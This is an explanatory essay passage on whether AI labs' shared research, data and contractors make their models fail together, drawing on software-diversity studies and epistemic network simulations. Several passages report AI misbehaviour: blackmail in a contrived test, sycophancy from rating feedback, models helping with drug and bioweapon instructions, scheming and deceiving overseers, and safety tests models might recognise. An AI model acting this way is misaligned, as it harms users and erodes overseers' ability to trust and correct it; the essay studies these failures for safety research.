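Sharing research explains quite well why labs use RLHF and have similar safety policies. It explains much less of the similarity in their models' mistakes, which probably comes from a common design and common data. Labs train Transformers on text from much the same internet, including the same errors, stories and textbooks. A lab that stopped reading its competitors' safety papers would still use this design and data for its next model.

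Models also inherit traits from other models. Labs often fine-tune a new model on answers that an older one wrote. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows that this can pass on unwanted behaviour even after researchers remove the examples that show it. The study used a version of Gemini that had been through only this kind of fine-tuning. Its peculiar habits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these two habits, while deleting the prompts did not.

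Whether training on models' answers makes labs more alike depends on whose answers they use. If each lab trains only on its own older models' answers, inheritance will preserve the differences between labs. The habits that Engels and Nanda studied were absent from other models. If several developers train on answers from one popular chatbot, they may all acquire its faults, even without sharing any research.

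Contractors also connect the labs, because companies that hire people to write and rate answers often serve several developers. Scale AI, for example, had worked for Google, Meta and OpenAI before Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Some customers began to leave after that. The same person might rate answers for two competitors in one week. The labs give raters different instructions, but a tired rater probably prefers long, confident answers whoever the client is. No public study appears to have measured how much this matters.

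Researchers who change jobs still have a similar effect, long after the early days of RLHF. Tomek Korbak helped lead the joint paper on written reasoning while at the UK's AI Security Institute, and later worked at OpenAI on its study of the same subject. Researchers who move bring knowledge of dangers as well as their favourite methods, so it is hard to say whether the labs would be safer if they did not move.

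Customers also push labs in the same direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become excessively flattering, partly because OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Every company with a popular chatbot can collect these ratings and has a reason to want more of them, so two labs could easily make this mistake at about the same time without ever communicating.

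If these causes account for most of the similarity, ending sharing would not make the labs very different. They would still have the same data, design and customers, but would no longer receive each other's warnings. A lab that wanted to be different would have to spend money on it, for example by developing a method that its competitors consider too expensive.

### AI systems that do alignment research

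Labs have begun to use AI agents to look for alignment methods, and this could become a stronger cause of convergence than any of these. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing their scores and code with each other.

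The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because, unlike the researchers, they could try again. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so labs have an obvious reason to use agents.

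For each fault, though, the agents tended to settle on one kind of method, usually the one that dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. That method descends from RLHF, which OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, nine years before the agents made their proposals.

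On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better, so they were not imitating blindly. Teams that explored more widely did not get better results. The setup also encouraged agreement, since the agents were copies of one model, read the same survey and could see each other's scores. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, they achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. That was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that sharing results helped.

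Now suppose that Alder and Birch each use their own agents and share nothing with each other. Both sets of agents read the same published papers and try what has worked before. Both labs may end up with the same method for sycophancy, and each may take its own agents' success as independent support for it. Two human teams could do this too, but they would be slower, and someone on one of them might have an eccentric favourite idea.

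Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry most about how labs will add up evidence from such research. An agent might write ten papers, each suggesting that the next model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong, so they are less reassuring than ten independent papers would be. Agents that share weights and training are likely to share assumptions too, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to check. Human researchers have the same problem to a lesser degree. This argument is theoretical, and how strongly it applies between labs depends on how much one company's agents resemble another's. The study of Claude Code and Codex suggests a moderate resemblance, at least in social science.

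A lab can also ask its agents for unusual methods. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted a proposal only if another model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The new methods scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

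## Whether teams that work apart make different mistakes

The case for separation assumes that labs which don't communicate will make different mistakes. Software engineers have studied this assumption for decades, because some of them have relied on it to keep aircraft and trains safe. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the programs and uses the majority answer, or takes a safe action if they disagree. Airbus used two programs to control the flaps of its A310, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the results differed.

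If two programs fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, both will fail on the same input only once in a million. It would be very hard to show by testing that a single program was that reliable. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in a thousand times. By the same reasoning, showing a rate of once in a million takes about 4.6 million tests.

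### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separate teams' programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other, but they could use any textbook.

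Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each was given a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so the joint failures were not limited to students who had shared a classroom.

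Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that testing catches random slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain after testing are the shared ones.

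Combining separate programs still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. But given the students' failure rates, the vote would have failed only about once if failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

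### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" rather than the technique itself. He and several former students thought stricter development rules would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

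In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that nobody at UCLA had published a statistical test of independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave its programmers less room to differ. In a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, researchers using a development method close to UCLA's had meanwhile also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, helped run the experiment.

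The students' programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, tiny by industrial standards, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other software. They rejected the assumption that the programs would fail independently, but they did not reject the use of several programs. Later evidence supports both views. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment in which using several programs had not been more reliable, on average, than using one.

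### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. One unusually bad program accounts for most of the 115, so the comparison probably understates how alike the others were.

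Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, their programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and programs from several companies' agents. When two programs from different agents both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller improvement than voting had achieved with the students' programs.

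In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, many of them small or old, on 224 shorter problems. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On their measure of reliability, averaged across the problems, the remaining programs scored 0.88 when used singly and 0.91 when five voted. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and telling a model to be unconventional barely changed where it failed.

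These results are consistent with other researchers' findings that AI models make correlated errors. They also show a drawback of variety, since no combination of models was more reliable than the strongest model alone. If one lab has a much better method than the others, adding a worse one for variety may not help.

### Why separate teams fail together

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model to explain how teams that work in complete isolation can still fail on the same inputs. The model's main idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

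Call the difficulty of an input *θ*. It is the probability that a team picked at random from all those who might have written the program will produce one that fails on that input. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on it is *θ*². To find how often both fail in ordinary use, we average this over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance,

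average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term on the right is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it can't be negative. Separate programs therefore fail together at or above the independent rate, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that half of all inputs never cause a failure and that the other half cause one with probability 0.2. Each program then fails on 10% of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on

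0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1% of them. In fact they fail together on

0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02,

or 2%. The teams have not influenced each other in any way. But if we see the first program fail, we know that the input came from the hard half, so the probability that the second fails too is 20% and not 10%.

The effect is much larger when the difficulty is concentrated in a few rare inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs are easy for everyone, and the rest cause failures with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.37%, more than 100 times as often, so the second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

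Labs could be in a similar position. If very persuasive models are hard for almost any method that relies on human judgement, two labs that both use such methods may fail together even if their staff have never met.

### Choosing methods with different weak points

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for the other. If *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are its difficulties under methods A and B, the probability that both programs fail is

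(average of *θ*ₐ) × (average of *θ*ᵦ) + covariance of *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, joint failure can be less likely than it would be if the two failed independently.

In the earlier example, suppose half of all inputs are hard for each method, again with a failure probability of 0.2 on those inputs. If the same half is hard for both, the programs fail together on 2% of inputs. If only a quarter of all inputs are hard for both, the rate is 0.25 × 0.04, or 1%, which is the same as for independent failures. If a tenth are hard for both, the rate is 0.4%. If no inputs are hard for both, the programs never fail together, although each still fails on 10% of inputs.

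The model also gives a reason to mix methods even when nobody knows which inputs are hard for each one. Because the average of (*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ)² can't be negative, a program built with A and one built with B fail together no more often than the average of the joint failure rates for two A programs and two B programs. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods either reduces joint failures or leaves them unchanged.

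If one method is much worse, though, mixing can do harm. Suppose both methods fail only on the same hard half of inputs, where A fails with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. Two A programs fail together 2% of the time, two B programs 18%, and one of each 6%. The mixed pair fails together less often than the average of the other two pairs, but three times as often as two A programs.

Working apart protects teams less against making the same mistakes than deliberately using different methods does, provided that the methods are of similar quality and have different weak points. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat separation without deliberate difference as the worst case for real systems that use several programs. They expect deliberate differences to do better, but say nobody knows by how much.

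The main practical difficulty is knowing where each method is weak. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, explains that engineers have some idea which kinds of mistake each method encourages, but not which inputs those mistakes will affect. Methods that look very different can still tend to fail on the same inputs, as the AI agents' programs in three languages did. Dung and Mai's table is a rough attempt to show where alignment techniques fail, though it lists general conditions rather than specific inputs.

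### Whether the teams have to stay apart

Strict separation can also make programs worse. Suppose one team notices an error in the specification and reports it to the project manager. If the manager sends a correction to both teams, the second team avoids the error but may also pick up the first team's view of the problem, including whatever that team has overlooked. If the manager corrects only the first team's copy, the teams stay separate, but the second team writes a worse program.

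Suppose the first team's program fails on 1% of inputs and the second team's would fail on 10% without the correction. If these failures are independent, both programs would fail together on 0.1% of inputs. The correction reduces the second program's failures to 1%, so the rate of joint failure by chance drops to 0.01%. Sending the correction is worthwhile unless the shared point of view makes both programs fail together on more than about an additional 0.09% of inputs.

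Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the 777's flight software because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements. It did use different kinds of processor. Strigini thinks strict separation is not really necessary, in which case a company could write separate versions without completely isolating its teams.

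*When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends Littlewood and Miller's model to teams that are not fully separate. It adds a third term to the formula for joint failure, for any uncertain influence on both teams, such as a correction, a change of deadline or a common set of tests. The term is positive if a shared influence tends to help both teams or hurt both on the same inputs. In that case, giving each team its own independent version of the influence reduces joint failures, as long as nothing else changes.

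That condition matters because managers often can't remove an influence without changing something else. For example, they could eliminate a common set of tests by not testing at all, but the programs would probably be worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes how testing improves each program but may leave the programs less diverse. The model also can't predict how large the benefit of separation will be, or whether a particular message between teams will do more good than harm.

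The third term can also be negative, in which case contact between teams makes them safer than isolation would. For example, a manager could wait until the first team has chosen an algorithm and then tell the second to use a different one. Suppose there are two algorithms, each with a failure probability of 0.2 on a different half of the inputs and zero on the other half. If isolated teams choose by tossing a coin, they pick the same algorithm half the time, and on average their programs fail together on 1% of inputs. If each team has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular algorithm, they pick the same one 82% of the time, and the rate rises to 1.64%. If the manager makes sure they choose differently, the rate is zero.

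Labs that all choose RLHF because it is well known are like isolated software teams that all favour the popular algorithm. Contact between labs could help them choose different methods, but it also makes a rival's method easier to copy, so it increases variety only if a lab has a reason to be different. The manager of a software project can order teams to use different methods, but no one has that authority over competing labs, and an agreement between them to divide up the methods could raise antitrust problems.

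### How far the comparison holds for labs

Programs in an N-version system can outvote one that makes a mistake, but one lab's model usually can't protect another lab's users this way. The results on joint failure are therefore much more relevant to the danger that all labs fail together than to the danger that a single lab fails.

In the example where each of two programs fails on 10% of inputs, at least one fails on 18% of inputs if the same half is hard for both, and on 20% if their hard halves don't overlap. Making the programs deliberately different eliminates joint failures in this example, but it slightly raises the chance that at least one fails. Where one lab's failure could cause a catastrophe, the equivalent of a corrected specification is well worth sharing.

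The student programmers also worked from a common specification, and the experiments had a reference program that gave the right answers. Labs write their own principles for how a model should behave, so their models may fail in more varied ways than the students' programs did. But labs have no reference model to check against, so if two labs' models agree on a wrong answer to a difficult question, there may be no way to tell that it is wrong.

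Engineers can also measure how often two programs fail together by running them a million times. An alignment method may face some of its most important tests only once, such as the first time a model is clever enough to deceive its overseers. Researchers can't estimate how often two methods fail together from a single event, and by then it may be too late to choose a different method.

Labs are also less separate than the students were, because they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Even without those connections, the students' programs failed together ten times as often as expected by chance. On the other hand, a lab can often learn from someone else's failure and start again, which a student whose program had a fault could not do.

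## Whether researchers who communicate less find better answers

Separate teams make many of the same mistakes, but separation could still help them find a better method. Researchers who always hear each other's results may all give up on a good idea after a few disappointing experiments. If some of them don't hear about those results, they may test the idea for long enough to discover that it works. Philosophers have studied this possibility with computer simulations, and social scientists have run experiments on people solving puzzles. Limited contact sometimes helps, mostly on hard problems, but it usually slows the work.

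### How a community can drop the better method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four medical researchers who choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on whichever treatment she thinks is better. Only work on the new treatment produces evidence about it, so if all four abandon it, they will never find out whether it was better.

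The researchers, A, B, C and D, initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D test it. Suppose it really is better, but both get a disappointing result. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. If she hears of both results, they fall to

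1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86,

which is a probability of 0.46, so she stops. The others were already more doubtful than D, so nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

If D knew only her own result, her probability would be 0.56 and she would carry on. Now suppose that each researcher hears only from her neighbours in a line that runs C, A, B, D, and that D's next two results are encouraging. Each of these results multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

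| | A | B | C | D | Who tests next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 | C and D |
| Everybody shares: after round 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.46 | nobody |
| In a line: after round 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | D |
| In a line: after round 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.66 | D |
| In a line: after round 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.74 | B and D |

B has now joined D, and if their results stay good, A will eventually join too, and C will hear from A. But D had a 40% chance of another disappointing result in the second round, which would have made her give up as well. Limited contact gives the researchers another chance to find the better treatment but doesn't guarantee that they will.

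Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each. Researchers in a circle, where each hears from only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than researchers in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. When the complete network succeeded, it was much faster. He also tried every possible network of three to six researchers, and those with fewer connections tended to be slower but more reliable. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched methods in the complete six-researcher network as in the most reliable six-researcher network.

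The simulated researchers know how to use both methods from the start and share only their results. Sharing safety evidence could therefore make labs' approaches less varied even if the labs kept their methods private. If Alder reported that its interpretability tools missed a deceptive model, Birch might abandon its own interpretability work, even though Alder may have been unlucky or used the tools badly.

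### Stomach ulcers and stubborn researchers

Zollman's main historical example, added in 2010, is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected both bacteria and excess acid since the 19th century. In 1954 a prominent specialist named Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach in samples from more than 1,000 patients, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory for about two decades. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 using a different stain. He and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

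Zollman suggests that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read or believed Palmer's study. That is plausible, but the case also shows that poor communication can do harm. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

Lykoudis was stubborn, and Zollman found that stubbornness can protect a good method too. In the 2010 version of the model, researchers estimate each method's success rate and differ in how much evidence it takes to move them. Suppose that two researchers both expect a method to work half the time, but one holds this view as firmly as if she had seen four trials and the other as if he had seen 400. If the method then works in three of ten new trials, her estimate falls to

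(2 + 3) / (4 + 10) ≈ 0.36,

while his falls only to

(200 + 3) / (400 + 10) ≈ 0.495.

When Zollman made his researchers very stubborn, the complete network became more reliable than the circle. Stubborn researchers don't abandon a method after a little bad luck, so they can safely hear everyone's results. Limited information and stubbornness each helped alone, but stubborn researchers in the circle heard too little to change their minds, and many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman called the aim "transient diversity", meaning variety in methods that lasts long enough for a community to test the alternatives but not so long that it never adopts the best one.

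Labs may already be fairly reluctant to abandon methods they have spent years building into their products. If so, they have less need to be shielded from each other's negative results, and secrecy could keep them attached to inferior methods. They are much more willing to copy a rival's success, as the rapid spread of RLHF and reasoning models showed.

### How hard the problem has to be

The two methods in Zollman's simulations are almost equally good, with the old one working 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

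The advantage of communicating less also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the circle found it in every run. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, about 100 times as many as the complete network's 20.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited contact helps only when the methods are similar in quality, the researchers are few, and each round produces little data. They never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's model, but they did in a related model where researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. When researchers did this 5% of the time, the circle did better than the complete network, but at 35% the complete network did better. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used another kind of model and likewise found that diversity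 and learning from others help only on sufficiently difficult problems.

Alignment meets some of these conditions. There are only a few frontier labs, but there are many more independent groups if each team inside a lab makes its own choices. Labs can get plenty of data on everyday faults such as flattery, which they can test for thousands of times in an afternoon, but little on whether a much more capable model would deceive the people overseeing it.

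Nobody knows whether the competing methods are similar in quality. If they are as close as in Zollman's simulations, it hardly matters which one labs adopt, because the worse method fails only one more time in a thousand. It is more worrying if the methods differ a lot but labs have too little data to tell. Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited contact helps more when batches of data are smaller, so the model gives some support to separation in that case.

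Even so, the model covers only errors caused by bad luck, which more trials eventually correct. But Palmer's stain would have misled him however many patients he examined. A safety test that AI models can recognise would mislead labs in the same way. Separate labs that all used it would all be wrong, and a different test would help them more than less contact would.

### Keeping variety without cutting contact

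It seems odd to respond to scarce data by letting fewer people see it. Rosenstock and colleagues would prefer that researchers share everything but either keep investigating methods that look unpromising or demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting one.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare the practical options and mostly reject limits on communication. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and could leave a community permanently divided. The limits would also slow research on easy problems for almost no benefit, and it is often unclear in advance which problems are easy.

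They prefer to use research funding, where most of the money could go to the most promising approaches and a smaller amount could be reserved for others. When experts disagree about what is promising, funders could reject the weakest proposals and choose among the rest by a weighted lottery. Long grants could protect groups that work on unpopular ideas, since a laboratory often can't change direction quickly. Funders would also have to compensate those researchers somehow, because they are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

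This would work less well for frontier labs, which pay for most of their own safety research. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge the general problem, noting that businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States. A public funder could still pay for the expensive methods that labs avoid, but it couldn't tell Alder to stop using RLHF.

Some people want to require companies to share their results. In simulations by Wu, a small group that reads everyone else's findings but keeps its own private reaches the right answer more often. The other researchers have less evidence, so they spend longer testing different methods, and the secretive group learns from their work. It can be right even when everyone else settles on the worse method. A lab that reads its rivals' safety papers and publishes none is in much the same position.

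Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary separation as a check on results. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation to produce images of a black hole, using different methods that they had first tried on test data. They compared their images only at the end. The images were similar, which was more convincing because the teams had not copied each other. Several auditors could examine one AI model in the same way.

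### Copying a better design

Much research consists of improving a design rather than choosing between two treatments. Suppose a design involves two yes-or-no choices. It scores 5 if both answers are no, 3 if only one is yes, and 9 if both are yes. A team that starts with both answers as no and changes one at a time will stay at 5, because either change lowers the score. It could reach 9 by copying a team that started with a different design.

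David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. In their model, people regularly copy the best design among their contacts. If none of their contacts has a better one, they change one choice in their own design and keep the change if it helps. According to the summary in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024), dense networks did best on simple problems and sparse networks did best on complex ones. In a dense network, everybody soon copies the same good design and nobody explores the alternatives.

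Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found another way to avoid this. She used groups of 100 and designs with 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives more than a million possible designs. Members of one group always copied the best design they could see, while members of the other copied a randomly chosen design that was better than their own. The second group was slower but ended with a better design in more than 74% of the settings she tried, and in all of them when people copied less often than every round.

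A lab could follow Wu's rule without hiding anything, by adopting a method better than its current one even if a rival has a still better one, but it has little reason to. When Wu mixed people who followed this rule with people who copied the best method, those who copied the best did better early on and later benefited from what the others had found. In a competitive market, most labs would presumably want to copy the best method.

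### Experiments with people

In a 2012 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people solve a complex problem online, sharing information through different networks. Poorly connected groups generally did worse, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's simulation would suggest.

In other experiments, less contact helped. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked teams of six to combine ingredients into a medicine. A successful recipe became an ingredient for later ones, so early choices determined what a team could discover afterwards. When all six people saw every discovery, they followed the same path and failed to reach the most advanced recipes. Teams that were divided into smaller groups with occasional contact were much more likely to reach them, because the groups explored different paths and then combined their results.

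These findings may be compatible. Variety was especially valuable in Derex and Boyd's task because the best recipes required discoveries from more than one path. If the main goal is to find one good answer, spreading it quickly may matter more. Alignment could resemble either task. Dung and Mai's proposal to put several safeguards on one model depends on combining methods, but a lab that wants the best way to stop flattery may need only one method.

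The timing of contact may matter as much as the amount. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people could see the others' solutions all the time, some only now and then, and some never.

Groups in constant contact produced better solutions on average than people working alone, but found the best route less often. Groups in intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact. Solutions improved most when people saw each other's work after a period apart. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their own best solutions had a similar effect to constant contact, raising the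 average but reducing exploration. A lab can therefore become too attached to its current method even without seeing its rivals' work.

### Sharing work in progress

The experiment closest to research at an AI lab took place on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) recruited 733 people to write a program that could analyse genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The problem came from researchers at Harvard Medical School, and the prizes totalled $6,000.

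The experiment ran for two weeks and divided people into three groups of similar size and skill. In the first group, nobody saw anyone else's program until the end. In the second, everyone could read every program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked privately for a week and then shared everything, including the first week's programs. Everyone could see the scores of the others in their own group. The table gives scores on a scale where the best program in the experiment gets 100.

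| | Shared at the end | Shared after a week | Shared immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the group that shared at the end. This may be because half the prize money in the group that shared immediately went to people whose earlier work the winners had used, so finishing first was worth less. A lab might similarly invest less in a method if its rivals could use each improvement the same day.

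People who shared immediately also tried 30% fewer approaches. This must be partly because they submitted fewer programs, but they also concentrated on popular approaches. Their programs were as concentrated as an equal split among about seven approaches, compared with ten in the closed group.

But the open group produced the best program by a wide margin. Its members studied each other's work closely, and all of their programs used approaches that turned out to have above-average potential. The group that shared after a week had the second-highest top score and the highest median, and its programs were nearly as varied as the closed group's.

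Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, so a single brilliant programmer could have changed the result. They warn that immediate sharing may not perform better on other problems, but are more confident that it increases reuse while reducing effort and variety. Their contest also scored programs automatically, so everyone could see which was best. If labs had only an unreliable safety test, immediate sharing could lead them all to copy the method that was best at passing it.

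The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that promotes experiments in innovation policy, concludes from the study that early disclosure is probably more useful when people already know a solution that works, and that disclosure at the end may be better when they don't. Labs know several ways to make a chatbot refuse requests for weapons advice, so they should probably share improvements quickly. They know of no reliable way to align a model much more capable than its overseers, which is a reason to let different attempts develop before comparing them.

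### How much a delay is worth

The evidence favours periods of separate work followed by full sharing over either permanent secrecy or constant contact. It doesn't show how long those periods should be, because rounds in a simulation don't correspond to a fixed amount of time and the experiments with people were short. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In Zollman's model it ranges from nothing to several percentage points, depending on the problem, and in the programming contest immediate sharing produced the best result despite the loss of variety.

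Smaldino and colleagues still think that almost anything that prolongs variety will improve a group's final answer, though the group will take longer to reach it. But in the models they review, people cooperate and agree on which solutions are better, whereas labs compete and often disagree about whether a safety method works at all.

All these studies measure how well a group finds a good answer, not how well it avoids a catastrophe along the way. A participant who picks a bad route in the travelling salesperson problem loses a few points and can try again in the next round. But a lab that hasn't yet heard about a rival's discovery might release a dangerous model.

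Suppose a year of separate work would raise labs' chance of eventually finding a sound method from 80% to 85%. If the delay also added a probability *q* of a catastrophe before the year ended, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.85 × (1 − *q*), so separation would be worthwhile only if *q* were below about 6%. For most alignment methods, *q* may be tiny today because labs can withdraw a faulty model. It could be much larger when delaying a warning that a particular kind of training makes models deceptive, so a lab that held back a half-finished method would still have good reason to share such a warning at once.

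## Ways to share evidence without sharing methods

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August both published what they had found. This was a way to warn each other about unsafe behaviour without having to explain how they trained their models.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It checked whether the models follow a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, resist jailbreaks, make up facts, or scheme, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor and then lying about it.

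Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, blackmail someone, report wrongdoing to outsiders or sabotage a task. Both labs relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. The results are therefore better evidence of how the labs had trained their models than of how safe the finished products were.

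Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any of the models, but it did find some worrying behaviour. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that this help included detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

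OpenAI's main results were:

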